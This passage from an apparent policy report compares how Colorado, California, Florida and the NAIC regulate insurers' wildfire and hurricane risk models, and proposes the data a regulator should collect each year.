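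| Where the owner finds the saving from each measure | In the letter | On the insurer's website |
| Grounds for appeal | Any disagreement with the score | An inaccurate score or discount, with evidence of protective work |
| Deadline for a decision | 30 days | 30 days |
| Can the public inspect the model? | Yes, once an insurer files it | No |

Colorado law lets owners appeal their risk score if they provide evidence of protective work, such as a new roof. They might have no right to appeal if the insurer recorded the wrong slope for their property, because slope isn't protective work. Colorado's commissioner could close this gap by adopting further rules.

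Colorado's definition of protective work on a property covers only work verified and certified by a programme such as Wildfire Prepared Home, while California's text doesn't specify how owners must prove their work. Requiring certification discourages gaming but adds to the cost for owners who have done the work properly.

Colorado's insurance commissioner, Michael Conway, doubted that the wildfire model most home insurers used produced accurate scores, according to *New Wildfire and Catastrophe Risk Model Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Hall & Evans. So he planned a bill requiring insurers to use models that could assess the risk accurately. The law that passed makes insurers give their models to the commissioner and justify their prices, but sets no accuracy standard. Superior, a town that the Marshall fire struck in December 2021, supported the bill in testimony to the legislature.

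It is too early to judge the results. If renewals are spread evenly over the year, only about five-twelfths of existing customers' policies had come up for renewal by the start of December 2026, so most owners would not yet have received their first yearly notice, let alone had time to fit new vents in response.

### Catastrophe models in California's rates

Until 12 December 2024, California's home insurers had to base the wildfire part of their overall rates on an average of past losses, not on catastrophe models. A long average dampens the swings that retraining models can cause, but it takes years to reflect new protection or a growing danger. The California Code of Regulations' *Use of Catastrophe Models*, which took effect that day, lets insurers use simulated losses instead.

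The insurer has to show that the model uses the best available science on protection at the property, community and landscape levels, including forest management and deliberate burning to remove fuel. Without this requirement, a town could install thousands of ember-resistant vents and see no change in the simulated losses.

The insurer must run the model on the homes it covered at the end of the latest year, so its earlier decisions about which homes to cover affect the result. An insurer that used a wildfire score to drop its riskiest customers will have a lower estimated loss the next time it files, even though the state's homes are as likely to burn as before.

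#### Reviewing the models

In California, a model advisor at the insurance department decides what information an insurer must file if it relies on a catastrophe model. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Pre-Application Required Information Determination ("PRID") Procedure*, that decision is valid for four years unless the model changes substantially. California doesn't approve the model for general use, and the insurer still has to prove that its own rates are justified.

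The department completed reviews of models from Verisk, Karen Clark & Company and Moody's in 2025. In a letter to Cotality, formerly CoreLogic, it set 5 January 2026 as the start of a fourth review. The other participants are an insurance agency and a Firewise community.

*The First PRID*, by the fire engineer Nate Wittasek, reports that the Verisk review took nearly seven months and 13 meetings. Verisk's model is a physical simulation of weather and fires across 13 western states, covering up to 100,000 simulated years. It accounts for six extra features of a property, including cleared space and whether the community belongs to Firewise. The department tested how the results changed with vegetation, building features and policy terms. These tests help check whether the model gives credit for protection, but a review done before the model is used cannot show how owners and insurers will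 react to the results.

#### The promise to cover more homes

To use a catastrophe model for homeowner's rates, an insurer must commit to covering homes in areas that the state considers distressed because of wildfire. The main target is a market share in those areas equal to 85% of the insurer's statewide share. For example, an insurer with 10% of the state's market would need 8.5% of the market in those areas.

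An insurer can instead promise to increase its policies there by 5%, or to take a similar number of customers from the FAIR Plan. These options can require far fewer new policies. Suppose the distressed areas have a million insured homes and an insurer with 10% of the state's market covers 20,000 of them. It would need to cover 65,000 more to reach the 85% target but only 1,000 more to grow by 5%.

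Mercury, Farmers and Pacific Specialty all chose the 5% option, according to a news story that Consumer Watchdog republished. Mercury expects to add just over 6,000 policies in the first two years and more than 38,000 in the long term, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Mercury Insurance and CSAA Expand Homeowners Coverage* (2025).

By 20 May 2026, the state had approved rate increases of 6.9% for Mercury, CSAA and USAA, 6.8% for Pacific Specialty and 1.5% for Farmers. The department's fact sheet from that date says nine groups had asked for 6.9% or less, but its list includes an 8.5% request from Horace Mann. Liberty Mutual, one of the 11 groups that have made commitments, asked to expand without a further rate increase, according to the department's *Insurance surge expanding options for Californians in wildfire distressed areas* (2026).

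The state hasn't said how many policies these insurers have sold under the programme. Consumer Watchdog counted promises of 12,189 new policies in their filings, alongside $571 million in rate increases the insurers had requested or secured. Only five of the ten companies seeking increases had promised to add policies, and some of the others said they already met the 85% target. The department called the count "incomplete and premature", as Sumagaysay (2026) reports in *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies*.

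The promised policies equal less than 2% of the FAIR Plan's total in mid-2026. That is a small return so far. Dividing the $571 million by the number of promised policies would be misleading, though, because the increases also pay for losses on homes the insurers already cover. The first two-year promises don't fall due until around the end of 2027. According to Wittasek, an insurer that fails to make reasonable progress has to file new rates without a catastrophe model.

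These rules may change before then. Jane Kim, who won the November 2026 election for insurance commissioner, plans to review them, as Jergler (2026) reports in *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*. She proposes a compulsory public programme for wildfire cover, with premiums based partly on each home's risk. The programme would need support from the legislature and the governor.

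Kim's programme would stop insurers from refusing wildfire cover because of a high score, and would bring the claims from all homes into one set of records. A public fund of $3 billion to $6 billion would help pay for retrofits, according to Ding (2026), in *New California Insurance Commissioner's Bold Plan For State-Run Wildfire Insurance*. But if the programme priced every home with the same model, owners it scored wrongly couldn't go to a competitor, so an independent appeal would be even more important than it is now.

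### Florida's commission and public model

Florida has reviewed hurricane models since the 1990s. After Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers in 1992, the legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, whose members include actuaries, engineers, a meteorologist and a statistician. The commission publishes standards that a model must meet before home insurers can use it to justify hurricane rates. A team of specialists visits the modelling company to examine its work, and the company can discuss trade secrets in closed sessions. When a model's acceptance expires, the company has to submit it for review again.

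The commission's review ends in a decision to accept or reject the model, unlike California's. The commission also gains experience by examining successive versions of the same models. The legislature later asked it to set standards for flood models too. The commission has no comparable process for wildfire, as Wittasek notes.

The state also pays for the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, developed by a team led by Florida International University. It simulates the physics of storms and estimates damage using engineering methods and claims data. Regulators can run data on an insurer's homes through it and compare the result with that of the private model behind a rate request. If the results differ, regulators can ask the insurer to explain the difference.

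A Florida homeowner can't appeal to the commission, because it judges models, not individual homes. Insurers in the state must tell homeowners about discounts for wind protection, and homeowners can then hire an inspector to record features such as shutters and roof straps on a standard state form. This lets them correct facts about the house, but not challenge the hazard estimate for its location.

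### The National Association of Insurance Commissioners

Few states can afford their own specialist commission. State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose centre for catastrophe models gives them training and technical help. In 2024 the NAIC set up a group on the data and models that insurers buy from other companies. The group has worked on a framework under which vendors would register with regulators and answer their questions directly. At present, regulators usually have to question the insurer, which may not know how the score works.

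The NAIC's 2023 bulletin on artificial intelligence says that insurers remain responsible for the results of systems they buy from vendors. The bulletin is more relevant to scores based on machine learning than to flood and fire simulations. NAIC bulletins and frameworks do not bind insurers until a state adopts them, and states can adopt different versions.

### How the rules affect the feedback

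Most of these rules apply at one point in the loop, either before an insurer uses a model or when an owner receives a score.

| Rule | Rewards real protection? | Reveals the score's effects? | Limits reliance on one vendor? | Checks the model before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, wildfire pricing | Yes, through premiums | Only on the owner's premium | No | State receives it with the rate filing |
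| California, catastrophe models | Yes, if the model captures it | No | No | Yes, but gives no general approval |
| California, promises to cover homes | No | Shows some changes in cover | No | No |
| Colorado | Yes, through prices or discounts | Only for the individual owner | No | State receives it, with no accuracy standard |
| Florida, commission and public model | Through separate wind discounts | No | Partly, by giving regulators a second estimate | Yes, against published standards |

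The pricing rules do the most to encourage owners with high scores to make their homes safer, and they can also improve the next version of the model. California requires insurers to support their wildfire prices with their own loss data, to the extent that the data are reliable. Records of protective work make those data easier to interpret.

None of the rules would reveal that a score had caused owners to neglect repairs or drop their insurance. An accuracy check could also miss this, as in the exaggerated-score example, so a regulator would have to track repairs and insurance coverage at the homes after the insurer started using the score.

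#### When insurers share a vendor

The rules also do little about many insurers relying on the same model. Suppose five insurers each wrongly refuse 10% of the safe homes in a county. If their errors are independent, all five will refuse only one safe home in 100,000. If they use the same score and cut-off, all five will refuse one in ten. The actual share would fall between these figures, because different models often use the same vegetation and building data.

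When insurers share a vendor, that vendor's performative power also increases. Its mistakes become harder to find, because no private insurer has claims from the homes they all decline.

California's review could encourage insurers to use the same few models. Once the department has reviewed a model, any number of insurers can rely on that determination for four years. An insurer that wants to use a new vendor's model has to go through another review or file all the information without a review. The review is still worthwhile, but the state should count how many homes depend on each model.

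Insurers can also switch models to get a result that suits them. The California Department of Insurance's *Catastrophe Model Form* (2026) requires them to explain why they changed model or vendor and to compare the results under each setting they could have chosen. This should make it harder to pick whichever model or setting supports the largest rate increase.

To protect individual homes, a regulator could require insurers to check a home's score against an independent model before refusing coverage because of that score. If the two scores conflicted, the insurer would send an inspector. A public wildfire model could provide the second score at low cost. Consumer Watchdog (2024) urged California to support such a model, and the state's review procedure allows for one.

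### Insurers' objections

Vendors argue that publishing their methods would let competitors copy them. Colorado addresses this concern by treating the models it receives as trade secrets. California keeps material from its reviews confidential at first, but makes the required information public once an insurer uses the model in a rate application. Three vendors completed California's review even though it could lead to disclosure.

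To appeal a score, owners need to know what the insurer believes about their property, such as that the roof is wooden, but they don't need the computer code. Colorado's approach protects vendors well but makes it hard for anyone outside the government to find an error that affects thousands of homes.

Insurers also worry that discounts will leave them with too little money to cover losses. The actuaries Scott and Alvarado (2023) warned in *Understanding new California wildfire ratings requirements* that the pricing rule could push rates below an adequate level. This can happen if the past claims used to set rates already reflect the benefit of protection. Suppose an insurer covers 600 unprotected homes with an expected fire loss of $1,000 each and 400 protected homes with an expected loss of $700 each. It charges every home the average, $880. If it then gives the protected homes a $300 discount,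 it collects $760,000 to pay for expected losses of $880,000.

The insurer can fix this by charging the unprotected homes $1,000 and the protected ones $700. Nobody then pays for anyone else's expected losses, although owners who can't afford to protect their homes pay more than before. The objection is therefore strongest when a state orders discounts quickly but is slow to approve the higher base price.

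An insurer that charged everyone $880 could lose the safer homes to a competitor and be left with customers who are riskier than its prices assume. This problem, called adverse selection, is a reason for insurers to discount premiums for protective work. A ban on wildfire scores would create the same problem for any insurer that obeyed it while others found substitutes. Rules that make every insurer count the same protective work reduce the risk that an insurer will be the only one offering a discount.

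Cost is a reasonable concern, but some rules would cost more than others. California has more than 8 million insured homeowners, according to Inland News Today's *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies* (2026). If a score letter cost an insurer $2 a year per customer, the statewide total would be about $16 million, but the $2 would be less than 0.1% of a typical $2,400 premium. Inspections and disputed appeals would cost much more per home.

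Model reviews are harder for small vendors and consumer groups. In the Verisk case, the model advisor ruled that participants could seek payment only after a later rate case that relied on the review. Wittasek gives the example of a public-interest lawyer whose work is worth $200,000 and who might wait two years to be paid or never be paid. California could pay for useful work when the review ends and recover the cost from insurers that later use the model.

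### What a regulator should collect each year

California already has much of the reporting system it would need to regulate how insurers use risk scores, but the main thing missing is the scores themselves. Each year the state collects counts of new, renewed, non-renewed and cancelled policies from insurers that cover about 98% of the homeowner's market, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Summary on Residential Insurance Policies and the FAIR Plan* (2025). In 2024 the NAIC gathered figures on premiums, claims and non-renewals by ZIP code from large home insurers, so a similar national collection is feasible.

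Insurers should report the following for each small area, separately for each band of scores:

| What to collect | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Number of homes, with the vendor and version behind each score | How many homes one model affects |
| Offers, refusals and premiums | Whether a score changes access or price |
| Non-renewals, with the reason | How many owners lose cover because of a score |
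| Verified protective work, with dates | Whether owners respond by making homes safer |
| Appeals and corrected scores | Which models make repeated mistakes |
| Fires or floods, damage and claims | Whether losses match the score after protection |

The regulator should also keep each home's record under a coded identifier, so that analysts can follow the home when its score or insurer changes. Area totals alone could hide opposite reactions that cancel out.

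Suppose an insurer adopts a new version of its wildfire model, which moves 2,000 homes into a higher band although nothing about the homes or their surroundings has changed. Their non-renewal rate rises from 3% to 12%. Among similar homes that stay in the same band, it rises from 3% to 3.5%. The new scores then account for about 8.5 percentage points of the increase, or 170 homes:

[(12% − 3%) − (3.5% − 3%)] × 2,000 = 170

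The regulator could then find out how many of the 170 owners went to the FAIR Plan, found another private insurer or went uninsured. In later years, it could compare their repairs and fire losses with those of the other group. The estimate would be wrong if the insurer had also decided to leave those streets for another reason, so the data need to include the reason for each non-renewal.

Insurers can't supply all the data the regulator would need. The FAIR Plan should record any score that led a private insurer to refuse a home, so that the regulator can use the plan's claims to check whether the refusals were justified. The regulator would also need building permits and damage inspections from local governments, and flood insurance data from FEMA.

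Publishing figures for a street with three houses could reveal a family's claims, so the public tables should combine small groups. Researchers could use the detailed records in a secure facility. The tables on premiums and non-renewals would be useful within a year or two, but those on losses would take much longer.
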